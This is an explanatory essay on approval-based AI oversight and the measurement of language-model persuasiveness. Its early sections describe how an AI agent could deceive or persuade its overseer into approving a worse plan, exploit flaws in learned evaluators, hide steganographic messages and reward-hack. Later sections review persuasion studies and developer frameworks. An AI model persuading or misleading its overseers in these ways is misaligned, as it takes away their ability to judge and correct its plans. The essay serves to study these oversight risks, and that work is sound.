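# How persuasive language models are, and what that means for oversight by approval

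## What approval-based oversight claims, and how persuasion could defeat it

Approval-based oversight is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system takes the actions a human would approve of, instead of pursuing a goal its designers fixed in advance. The overseer is the person or group whose ratings decide what the system does or what its training rewards. The approach is attractive because nobody has to write down human values precisely enough for a powerful machine to follow. The overseer only has to judge whether a proposed action is good.

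Oversight by approval depends heavily on how well the overseer judges, and people change their minds for bad reasons as well as good ones. Since 2023 researchers have run controlled experiments on how well language models, the systems behind chatbots, shift people's opinions and factual beliefs. By 2026 the models were more persuasive than trained human experts in text conversation. Persuasion here means changing a belief, opinion or action by communication, whether by good means or bad. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment. Persuasive skill is not a defect in itself, since an agent with a sound plan also has to persuade its overseer, but the worry is that an agent could use it to win approval for a bad plan.

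### Christiano's proposal

In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to goal-directed agents, which choose whatever they expect to bring about some outcome. In his example, before each action an agent named Arthur estimates the rating that a human named Hugh would give every option if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the option with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to actually consider the options. In the easiest version, Arthur asks a system that understands plain English what number from 0 to 1 Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.

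In chess, a goal-directed player makes the moves that win, while Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good. If Hugh is a middling player, he will give a low rating to a brilliant sacrifice whose point he can't see, and Arthur won't play it. If Arthur is the weaker player, it won't find the strong moves. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so Christiano put the quality of Arthur's decisions at the level of the weaker player. To raise that level, he planned to start with simple agents and simple overseers and scale up both together, with each generation of agents helping to build a more capable overseer for the next.

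Christiano's main reason for accepting such a ceiling was that he expected the design to fail gently. If Hugh is bored and rates everything after a glance, Arthur becomes a careless worker, and Hugh notices and fixes the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction, but Arthur has no such reason as long as Hugh would disapprove of hiding and resisting. Christiano later pictured the correct reading of human preferences as lying in a wide crater of readings that are good enough. Even an agent with a vague grasp of people can guess that its user would disapprove of being killed, and an agent anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do without trying to influence the answer.

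Ratings can still mislead an entirely honest Arthur. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge with a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh's scale has to reflect how much worse a collapse would be than a detour. Trial and error can correct mistakes of this sort, as Christiano expected.

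Christiano allowed one exception to gentle failure. A mistake stays hidden if Hugh approves of the actions that conceal it. Christiano was thinking of Hugh doing this deliberately, which he thought unlikely. But the mistake would also stay hidden if Hugh approved because the agent had convinced him to.

### How an agent could win approval for a bad plan

An overseer has the upper hand when the agent gains nothing by misleading them, because their ratings reflect what they would endorse if they knew what the agent knows. Gentle failure depends on the overseer having the upper hand. Without it, an agent that maximizes a human's evaluation can score highly either by doing something the human would endorse if fully informed or by deceiving the human about what it is doing.

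The second route requires the agent's persuasion to raise a worse action's rating above a better one's. Suppose a fully informed overseer would rate plan A at 70 out of 100 and plan B at 60. If the agent can describe plan B in a way that adds 15 points, but knows no such description for plan A, plan B wins with 75 and the overseer gets the worse plan while believing it is the better one. If the agent can add 15 points to any plan, the ranking stays the same and the overseer loses only an accurate sense of how good the plans are.

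*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, illustrates the problem with an eight-year-old who owns a company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can ask each candidate to explain their strategy and pick the one whose explanation makes the most sense. Since the child can't tell which strategies are best, the job may go to a "Sycophant" with a terrible strategy that sounded good, who then carries it out faithfully. This can happen without anyone lying, since the Sycophant may be sincere. The analogy assumes a very wide gap between judge and candidate, and the gap between real overseers and real models would have to be measured.

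One of Christiano's readers made a harsher version of the objection, which imagined an unlimited computer and an atom-by-atom scan of Hugh. For every action Arthur could take, a simulated Hugh reads a detailed description and turns a dial to show how much he approves. Arthur takes the action with the highest setting. The reader argued that some descriptions would brainwash Hugh into turning the dial all the way up, and that the search would find them. The reply had two parts. An agent that searches over single actions will not assemble a long campaign of brainwashing, though it may find a single action that brainwashes Hugh. And the winning action need not be harmful once Arthur carries it out, because it wins through its description's effect on Hugh. These points reduce the danger but do not restore Hugh's advantage, and the same reply conceded that a search that goes far enough will find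 actions that Hugh misjudges, even if the process proposing them is dumb.

### Asking the overseer before the deception

Perhaps the agent would never deceive the overseer, because it would first need a plan to do so, and the overseer would reject that plan.

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) reaches this answer through "wireheading", which means an agent taking over the source of its reward instead of doing its task. An ordinary reinforcement learner (a system that learns by trial and error to collect reward) predicts its reward and acts to raise the prediction, so it gains by hacking the reward source. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading because a design change removes it. If the agent scores plans with its current utility function, a plan to rewrite that function scores badly and the agent drops it. The hard problem remains when the function has to refer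 to something the agent can usually manipulate, such as how much the human likes a plan. In Demski's reading, approval-directed agents apply the same fix one level up, by putting the human inside the loop that selects actions. The agent maximizes approval of each action separately, without planning to maximize approval overall.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would resemble the human brain, restated the argument in March 2026. An agent that maximizes the output of a human's evaluation will manipulate or deceive the human to raise it. But if the current human evaluates the agent's plans, "brainwash the human" gets a low score, because the human hasn't been brainwashed yet.

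The timing of the rating matters because an agent's actions can deceive the overseer. Under step approval, the overseer rates each proposed action before the agent takes it, by whether it looks wise. Under outcome approval, the overseer waits to see the results, and by then an agent that meant to deceive them may already have done so.

Byrnes thinks that people are already motivated by something like step approval, and gives pride as an example. Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval but doesn't scheme to trick Hugh into thinking him honest, even when he is sure it would work. Although the scheme would impress Hugh later, Alex drops it because, while considering it, he imagines Hugh being appalled. If brains can work this way, step approval is at least compatible with high intelligence. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build an AI that works the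 same way, and he rejects the training methods that Christiano developed for the purpose.

He also describes two difficulties that he credits to Demski. The first is that no actual person can do the rating. A human considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, an AI doing useful work might need billions or trillions of evaluations, and it would represent its plans in terms no human can read. A learned stand-in for the overseer has to rate them instead, and it can be wrong. Its errors won't be random, because an agent that searches for the highest-rated action is in effect also searching for places where the stand-in rates too high. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, starts from the observation that all contemporary machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack, meaning inputs designed to make them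 err. The stand-in would be a machine learning system too, so it would share this vulnerability.

The second difficulty is a stricter version of Christiano's ceiling. When the overseer only watches from outside, the agent can still think thoughts the overseer couldn't follow. Once a copy of the overseer's judgment rates every step of the agent's thinking, the overseer's knowledge limits the thinking too. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring an exotic state of matter. The overseer has never heard of it and can't say whether the idea is promising. Demski's version of the complaint is that planning ahead has obvious advantages, and an agent that gives it up may lose to agents that don't.

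Demski's answer works against a plan to deceive if the overseer can recognize it. For example, an overseer can easily reject a proposal to flatter them until they stop checking. The answer works much less well against an agent that persuades the overseer with a misleading account of its plan. That agent deceives the present overseer at the moment of rating, so there is no earlier overseer to consult who has not been deceived.

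### Christiano's grounds for hope, and the informed oversight problem

Christiano addressed this danger in later work on reward design. He wrote that a powerful learner may find actions that exploit flaws in a reward, so the rating process has to be secure against attack. His first line of defense was to delay executing an action while the overseer inspects it. This doesn't stop attacks that the overseer cannot recognize or attacks that do their damage during the inspection, and a persuasive message could be both.

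Despite these, he saw reason for hope because the overseer can be smarter than the agent and can have access to some of the agent's thinking.

A human overseer will not stay smarter than the agent without help, so Christiano proposes iterated amplification. The human works with many copies of the current agent, splitting hard questions into easier ones, and this team oversees the training of the next agent, which then joins the next team. At each stage, the overseer only needs to be a little smarter than the agent being trained. An attacker can usually pick one line of attack while the defender has to guard against all of them, but access to the agent's thinking makes up for this disadvantage, because an overseer who sees which line the agent chooses can put all their effort into that one.

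The first ground is not enough by itself, because a smarter judge can still fail to see through a less clever agent. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why. A strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A. B cares about some quantity U. A produces an action y, and B gives it the reward B(y). B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A if, for every y A might choose, A's own expectation of B(y) − U(y) is zero. Roughly, this means A can't foresee which way the estimate will err. If the condition holds, A does best by B's ratings exactly when it does best by U, and B has the upper hand in the full sense. The condition can fail even though B is smarter, because A may think of things while producing y that B never thinks of.

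The entry's example is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. A finds one solution and gives B only some of its squares. B wants to reward partial answers that belong to a complete solution. B can easily solve the puzzle, but most of the solutions B finds don't match A's squares, which tells B little about whether a matching solution exists. A knows whether its squares belong to a solution and B doesn't, so A could fill them in carelessly and get the same reward.

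According to a comment on the Arbital entry, this case is easy to fix because A can hand over the whole grid and B can make the reward depend on it. The entry's other examples are harder to fix. Suppose B wants pictures of cats that contain no steganographic message (text hidden in the fine detail of the image) but can't tell which pictures are clean. B then has to give every picture the same score. A has nothing comparable to the full grid to offer, because although someone who knows of a hidden message can reveal it, there is no short proof that a picture has none. Most real decisions, according to the same comment, have arguments on both sides, so the problem is how to get the arguments against an action from an agent that is trying to get it approved. Debate between models is one attempt to do this, and giving the overseer AI advisers is another.

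An overseer could also refuse any action they don't understand. This is safe, but it rules out actions that work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. An agent that has absorbed a great mass of training data will know of many such actions, while the overseer has to assess each one without that background. If the overseer instead approves whatever has worked before, the agent may again know something they don't, such as why an action that looked successful was a mistake. Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, since the agent can make the explanation convincing too. Much therefore depends on the second ground for hope. An overseer who can read the agent's reasoning knows what the agent knows, and can then benefit from being smarter than the agent.

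### Training can find the flaw without the agent's intending it

Both grounds for hope assume that the agent thinks up the attack. A reader replied to Christiano that the attack could come from the training process, which tries many variations of an agent and strengthens those that earn high reward. If one variation's reasoning about an unrelated subject happens to earn high reward by triggering a flaw in the overseer's evaluation, training will strengthen it. The agent never considers how to fool the overseer, so an overseer who reads its reasoning will find no plan to do so.

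This matters because developers build models this way. Christiano's Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after long thought. An approval-optimized model is instead trained to raise the ratings people actually give, which are often quick, and training keeps whatever behavior raises them. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. In 2014 Christiano doubted that a search which judges agents only by their behavior could yield an approval-directed agent, but he later came to think it probably could.

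The FAR.AI essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* takes a position close to the reader's. It describes exploiting the overseer as part of the training objective when one AI system provides the feedback for training another, as in most proposals for helping humans oversee stronger models. The "adversary" could be "a relatively stupid optimization process" rather than a superintelligence. One example is stochastic gradient descent, the routine procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time.

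Another researcher in the exchange with Christiano's reader was more hopeful. He or she argued that gradient descent is slow and continuous, so a flaw should grow in small steps, and an overseer helped by a slightly earlier version of the model could catch it partway and retrain from a point before it began. The overseer could retrain on suspicion alone. The reader answered that a dumb process with enough computing power will eventually find every flaw within its reach, and that later training methods may be neither slow nor dumb. The more hopeful researcher agreed that nobody yet knew how an overseer would look for such attacks.

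*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) reviews a year in which developers scaled up reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Models turned to reward hacking, scoring well in ways nobody intended, and according to the essay this grew worse and more sophisticated with scale. That supports the general point that training finds weaknesses in whatever does the grading. But the graders in this case were mostly automatic checks, and a person reading an argument may have fewer weaknesses than a test script, or different ones.

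There is also a plausible argument that training for approval can work. Developers carefully evaluate a sample of the model's decisions, with help from other AI systems. If the evaluation is good enough that any action the model knows to be bad has a low expected rating, then the ratings rank actions by how good they are, and training favors models that try to do good things. A more pessimistic argument is that in almost any complicated task, a model could score slightly higher by telling its raters what they want to hear or by playing down a small fault, and training rewards it for doing so. Which argument is closer to the truth depends on how hard it is to fool the overseer compared with doing the task well, and on what the model learns from its ratings.

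### What the pessimistic inference needs

Persuasion experiments can provide indirect evidence about the first of those quantities, the difficulty of fooling the overseer. The evidence is indirect because the people in them are mostly survey participants with nothing to oversee. Five things must be true for the finding that models persuade survey participants to show that an agent trained for approval can mislead its overseer.

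1. **Models out-persuade people.** Courts, employers and voters have long experience of human advocates. An overseer who can cope with a skilled human advocate has little new to fear from a model that is no better at it.

2. **They do so for false conclusions too.** A model might persuade well only because it has good evidence and lays it out clearly. Its skill would then lift sound plans more than unsound ones, and the overseer's ranking would survive.

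3. **Training for approval brings this out unprompted.** A model that argues for a falsehood when a researcher tells it to might never do so otherwise. The inference needs the pressure of ratings to be enough, with nobody asking for deception, and experiments on models trained for approval test this directly.

4. **It works on overseers and not only on survey participants.** A participant gives a few minutes to a question that may not matter much to them. An overseer may be an expert with time, records to check, a stake in the answer and a standing suspicion of the agent.

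5. **Help for the overseer does not cancel it.** Overseers don't have to judge alone. A second model can argue the other side or advise them, and developers can restrict what the agent is allowed to say. If such measures give back what the agent's persuasiveness takes away, the overseer keeps the upper hand even when the other four links hold.

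## How persuasion by language models is measured

In a persuasion experiment, researchers ask people for their opinion on an issue, randomly assign them to different persuaders or a control group, and ask again afterwards. The persuader is the party trying to change someone's opinion, and the persuadee is the person whose opinion is measured. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between people who met the persuader and the control group, usually in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100.

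Two series of experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, illustrate most of the choices in measuring persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults to discuss politics with 19 models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders, from crowd workers to champion debaters.

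### Choosing an issue and an outcome

An issue is only useful for measuring persuasion if people's agreement can still increase, since someone who already agrees at 95 out of 100 can't rise by 10 points. The 2025 experiments covered 707 issues, so no single easy topic could determine the result. The 2026 experiments used only ten UK policy stances so that the human persuaders could prepare, and the debaters voted on which stances they expected to argue best.

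Studies usually measure persuasion by changes in opinion. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had persuadees rate their agreement with three items from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and averaged the three ratings. An opinion score doesn't show whether the persuasion was good or bad, because someone who moves 10 points towards a carbon tax may have learned something true or come to believe something false. Researchers know the right answer to a factual question, so they can have a persuader argue for a wrong one and count persuadees' errors. The error count is closer to what an overseer needs to know, as long as persuadees can't look the answer up.

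Researchers can also measure behavior. In the last of the 2026 experiments, persuadees received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. A donation is harder to fake than an opinion, though £1 is a small sum. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work showing that effects on attitudes and behavior can be uncorrelated, so a study of one is weak evidence about the other. An overseer's rating is partly an attitude and partly a behavior, because it is a stated judgment that decides what an agent does.

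An easier method is to ask readers which of two texts is more persuasive, but this doesn't show that anybody changed their mind. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared such judgments with a formal measure of who won. Thirteen students and nine configurations of language models debated under rules that tracked each side's commitments. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. Crowd workers who read excerpts ranked all nine model configurations above every student, but under the formal rules the students were competitive with the models. An overseer who approves whatever sounds most persuasive is relying on the same kind of judgment as the crowd workers.

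### Assigning persuadees to persuaders

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation starts, so a later difference should come from the persuader or from chance. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had models and human persuaders online at the same time, and software assigned each persuadee as they arrived. Some persuadees went to an active control, a chat with a model about a neutral, non-political topic. They also spent time typing to a chat partner, so any effect of that on people's answers should occur in every group.

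The persuader can send a single message or hold a conversation. A single message is easier to standardize and suits studies of leaflets or social media posts. A conversation lets the persuader answer objections and is more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message, and the older GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points further. Conversation also more closely resembles oversight in which the overseer questions the agent before rating its plan.

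Researchers have to decide whether to tell persuadees that they face an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) didn't tell them. They also didn't ask persuadees to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Concealment separates the effect of the argument from people's feelings about AI, but an overseer knows that the agent is an AI. They also cite evidence that labeling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. This suggests that knowing makes little difference to ordinary readers, although a label is a much weaker warning than a reason to distrust a particular agent.

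Some studies also measure how well models persuade other models. Bozdag and colleagues (2025) built Persuade Me If You Can, an automated framework in which models try to persuade each other, as an alternative to slow and costly human studies. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had models judge 15 legal cases on which real appeal judges had disagreed. A good judge has to be open to argument without simply following the better advocate. Because these cases have no agreed right answer, Suttle and Lillis varied the quality of the advocate on each side and measured how much the verdict depended on it.

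Language models are doubtful substitutes for people as subjects in persuasion experiments. When the AI developer Anthropic had models score persuasiveness, their scores did not correlate well with people's. But experiments on persuading models are direct evidence about systems in which a model oversees an agent, which would be necessary if the agent produced more plans than any human could rate.

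### What the numbers mean

In an invented example, three groups start with an average agreement of 50. One talks to a model, another talks to a human persuader, and the third is an active control.

| Group | Before | After | Change | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50 | 62 | +12 | 10 |
| Human | 50 | 57 | +7 | 5 |
| Control | 50 | 52 | +2 | – |

The control group's score rose by 2 points to 52 without anyone arguing for the idea, perhaps because people liked it more after thinking about it again. Subtracting 52 from the other groups' final scores gives a persuasive effect of 10 points for the model and 5 for the human. A newspaper could correctly report either that the model moved people 5 points more than the human did or that it was twice as persuasive.

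Without a control group, the researchers would see only the rises of 12 and 7. They would attribute to each persuader 2 points it didn't cause, and conclude that the model was 1.7 times as persuasive as the human instead of twice as persuasive. The error could be much larger. If the control group had ended at 56, the same final figures of 62 and 57 would mean effects of 6 and 1, making the model six times as persuasive. The gap between model and human is 5 points in each case, so a study without a control group can still show which persuader did better. But it can't show how persuasive either of them was, and any ratio between them is unreliable.

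Ratios are also unstable when the smaller effect is uncertain. If a human persuader's true effect could be from 2 to 8 points, a model with an effect of 10 points could be between 1.25 and 5 times as persuasive.

For an overseer, the effect in points matters more than the ratio, because it shows whether persuasion could lift a worse plan above a better one. Even the average in points can mislead, because an average effect of 10 could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. If two plans are 30 points apart, only the second pattern would change any decisions, and it would change a fifth of them. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many initial opponents of a policy ended up supporting it, which is closer to counting changed decisions.

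The statistical model for the 2026 opinion experiments predicts a persuadee's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue, the group and the number of conversations they have already had. It also allows for some persuaders being better than others and some persuadees being easier to move. Because 56 debaters held 1,030 of the conversations, treating those conversations as independent would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

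### Anthropic's 2024 study

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an early study published by Anthropic in April 2024, tested single messages. The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected people to have less settled views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each. Three participants per claim each wrote about 250 words defending it, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five of Anthropic's Claude models wrote arguments of the same length under four prompts, one of which allowed them to make up facts and sources. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. The study had 3,832 participants in all.

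Newer models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class. The most persuasive, Claude 3 Opus, scored below the human writers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most readers either kept the same rating or raised it by one point.

Anthropic concluded that Claude 3 Opus was roughly as persuasive as humans. That is reasonable, but only three people read each argument, so the study could have missed a real difference because of noise. Anthropic also noted that its writers were not experts in persuasion, so a professional might have been more persuasive than the model. But the models' scores were averages over all four prompts, and the prompt that allowed fabrication was the most persuasive overall, so the averages probably understate how persuasive the models could be.

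The control condition was weaker than an active control. Readers saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their answers. This shows that they weren't answering at random, but since people are already certain of such facts, it doesn't show how much opinions about space exploration change simply because people are asked twice.

### Common faults and how to spot them

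People who find a persuader tiresome may quit before the second rating. Suppose 100 people talk to a human persuader and move by 5 points on average. If 10 who didn't move at all drop out, the average among the rest is 5.6. A dropout rate that differs between groups is therefore a warning sign. In the 2026 experiments, between 3.5% and 5.0% of persuadees dropped out, and in two of the four experiments the model and control groups lost fewer than the human groups. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the result with Lee bounds, a method that removes people from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have lost the same share. The model was still ahead when the people removed were those with the highest final scores, which is the worst case for the model.

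People may also report a change of mind because they think the researcher wants one. An active control doesn't correct for this, because a chat about a neutral topic gives them no hint of which answer the researcher wants. If people are equally eager to please after talking to a human and after talking to a model, the error inflates both measured effects but cancels when researchers compare them. A shift that disappears soon after the session would be one sign of this error. Hackenburg and colleagues still detected an effect of the models months later, which is hard to explain as politeness.

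Models also write much more than people. The human debaters in 2026 averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write one, while the models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. This difference is a fault if researchers want to know whether models argue better, because that comparison needs messages of similar length. But if they want to know what an agent could do to an overseer, they should let it write as much as it would in practice.

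Matching the lengths is harder than it sounds, because models follow word limits only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave each model a new target every day:

target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already finished. If E is 54 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first half, its next target is (54 − 30) / 0.5, or 48 words. The restricted models averaged 55 words overall.

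A model's win means little if the human persuaders were weak. Random crowd workers with a small bonus are easy to recruit, but their performance is weak evidence of what a skilled advocate could do. Hackenburg and colleagues added three other groups: the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major competition, and professional canvassers. Each group had a top prize of £1,000. The chat software still limited the human persuaders somewhat, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

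Researchers can also make a model less persuasive than it could be by giving it a poor prompt. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told to be as persuasive as they could.

The last common fault, small-study bias, is visible only across many studies. Suppose models are truly 2 points more persuasive than people, and individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 25 points (again, invented numbers). With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the measured gap is 5 points, so the gap has to reach about 10 points to count as statistically significant. Any study of this size that finds a significant lead for the model has therefore overstated it about fivefold or more. If researchers publish only those studies, the literature will greatly exaggerate the gap. With 5,000 people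 in each group, the standard error is only half a point, so a study can detect the true gap without overstating it much. A sign of this bias is therefore that small studies report larger effects than big ones. Preregistration, or publishing a study's plan before collecting data, makes it harder to hide disappointing results, and all four of the 2026 experiments were preregistered.

### Persuasion as a risk threshold

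Some AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise extra safeguards when a model reaches them. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and graded each from "low" to "critical".

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked capabilities in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under that version, a tracked capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It held that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and continued to investigate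 influence operations.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category, its label for risks it studies but doesn't yet track. Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

In contrast, Google DeepMind announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation five months later, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. A company representative told Axios that the company's new tests for harmful manipulation included human participants.

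*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine such studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers assigned participants to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison condition with no AI. They measured participants' beliefs and behavior, such as simulated investment decisions. They also recorded how often the model tried manipulative tactics and how well it succeeded. The models used these tactics most when told to. Success in one domain did not predict success in another, so a model that passes a safety test on dietary supplements could still be dangerous in finance. For the same reason, tests in these domains would not show how well the model could persuade an overseer about its own plans.

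Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published in April, describes its threshold for manipulation as exploratory. That version introduced lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation. It was the newest version Google DeepMind listed in July 2026.

By May 2026, OpenAI had brought the subject back in a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Harmful manipulation is one of the framework's four systemic risks, and the only one without graded tiers. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better answer to many of these risks than testing models beforehand. Monitoring can catch an influence campaign run through OpenAI's products, but it comes too late if a model has already misled the people who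 trained it and approved its release.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both define manipulation mainly as something people do to the public with a model's help, and they deal with threats to oversight separately. OpenAI has a research category for models that undermine safeguards, for instance through deception or by colluding with the models that monitor them. Google DeepMind has a warning level for models stealthy enough to get around basic oversight. Neither definition mentions a model that persuades its human overseer to approve a bad plan.

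## Comparing models with human persuaders on opinions

Whether models are more persuasive than people depends on who the people are. Researchers have compared models with human persuaders since late 2022, at first with laypeople and later with professionals. The earliest models did about as well as laypeople. By 2026, models outperformed champion debaters and professional canvassers by roughly 4 to 6 points on a 100-point scale.

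### Messages by laypeople and professionals

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments from November and December 2022 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, both long obsolete. The 4,829 American participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a short message and rated their support again. Some read a message by a model, others read one by a layperson, and a control group read something irrelevant, such as a text on the history of skiing.

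The models' messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points compared with the control group, and the laypeople's messages raised it by 3.4. For a ban on assault weapons, the increases were 1.8 points for the models' messages and 2.4 for the laypeople's. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals rule out a lead of much more than 2 points for either side. A 2-point lead would still be large relative to these effects, since it is more than half of the biggest one. The comparison also involved only some of the participants, because the third experiment had no human writers and only about 1,600 people in the other two read a message that came straight from a model or a layperson.

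Another group read a message that an earlier participant had chosen from five the model wrote. Across both issues, the chosen messages moved readers 0.9 points further than the unchosen ones, though the uncertainty interval just reaches zero. Training for approval also selects what people like best, on a much larger scale, so even a small gain from one choice among five is of some interest.

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared messages by professional political consultants with messages by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Their 4,955 American participants read about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether U.S. elections are rigged. Each message argued for or against a statement, such as that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. In some conditions GPT-4 wrote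 in the voice of a Democrat or a Republican, because people tend to be more open to those who resemble them. On average, this role-play did not reliably change how persuasive the messages were, even when the voice matched the reader's party.

When GPT-4 wrote in the voice of the reader's party, its messages arguing for the three statements moved people 4.2 points further than the consultants' messages did. Its messages arguing against the statements moved people 1.1 points further, a difference that could be due to chance. Without role-play, GPT-4 led by 3.0 points when arguing for the statements and by 2.4 points when arguing against them.

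These averages combine different results for right-leaning and left-leaning arguments. The role-playing GPT-4 led the consultants by 6.7 points when arguing that elections are rigged, 4.9 when arguing for deportations and 5.9 when arguing against vaccine mandates. On the left-leaning side of the same issues, the gap was under 2 points and neither had a significant lead. GPT-4 may have been unusually good at right-leaning arguments, but it is at least as plausible that the consultants wrote weaker arguments for the right-leaning side than for the left.

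Campaign advertisements are another professional benchmark. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, run in August 2025, participants either chatted with one of four models or watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a human advocate made the case. The models raised the share of people who supported letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The models raised the share who opposed a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points. The minimum-wage video failed to load, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect at 5.9 points by taking the result from their own earlier study and adjusting it for differences between the two samples.

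These figures count people who ended up on one side, so they can't be compared with average shifts on a scale from 0 to 100. The formats were also very unequal, since the model wrote 614 words in a typical chat, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. The result is useful to a campaign choosing between a video and a chatbot in these formats, but it doesn't show that the models argued better than the advocate word for word.

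### Live debate with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or each other between December 2023 and April 2024. The topics were 30 social and political propositions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random, and each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion and lasted about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

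The study has two well-known figures, and they are the same result. With the personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who lacked the data. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If two persuaders are equally good, each should come out ahead in half of the comparisons that aren't ties, which is odds of 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, and as a probability this is

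1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debater in 64.4% of the comparisons without a tie. This doesn't mean that it changed the minds of 64.4% of its opponents, and the 81% increase in odds doesn't show that it moved opinions 81% further. The confidence interval for the increase in odds runs from 26.0% to 160.7%, so the 64.4% figure could be anywhere from 56% to 72%.

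Without the personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which corresponds to winning 55% of the untied comparisons, but this result was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a modest human lead to a GPT-4 lead of 77.3%, nearly as large as the headline figure. With so few debates, this condition could easily have missed a substantial advantage, though people often describe it as showing parity. Humans who received the personal data did no better than humans without it. They had only a few minutes per stage to read the profile and work it into an argument.

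Salvi and colleagues also made the task unusually hard for the persuaders. Each human participant argued for one side, and the researchers measured whether their opponent had persuaded them of the other. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move toward the position they had been defending. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data led humans by 0.36 on the five-point scale, equivalent to 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. But people who debated humans had on average moved away from their opponent's position, and the study had no control group.

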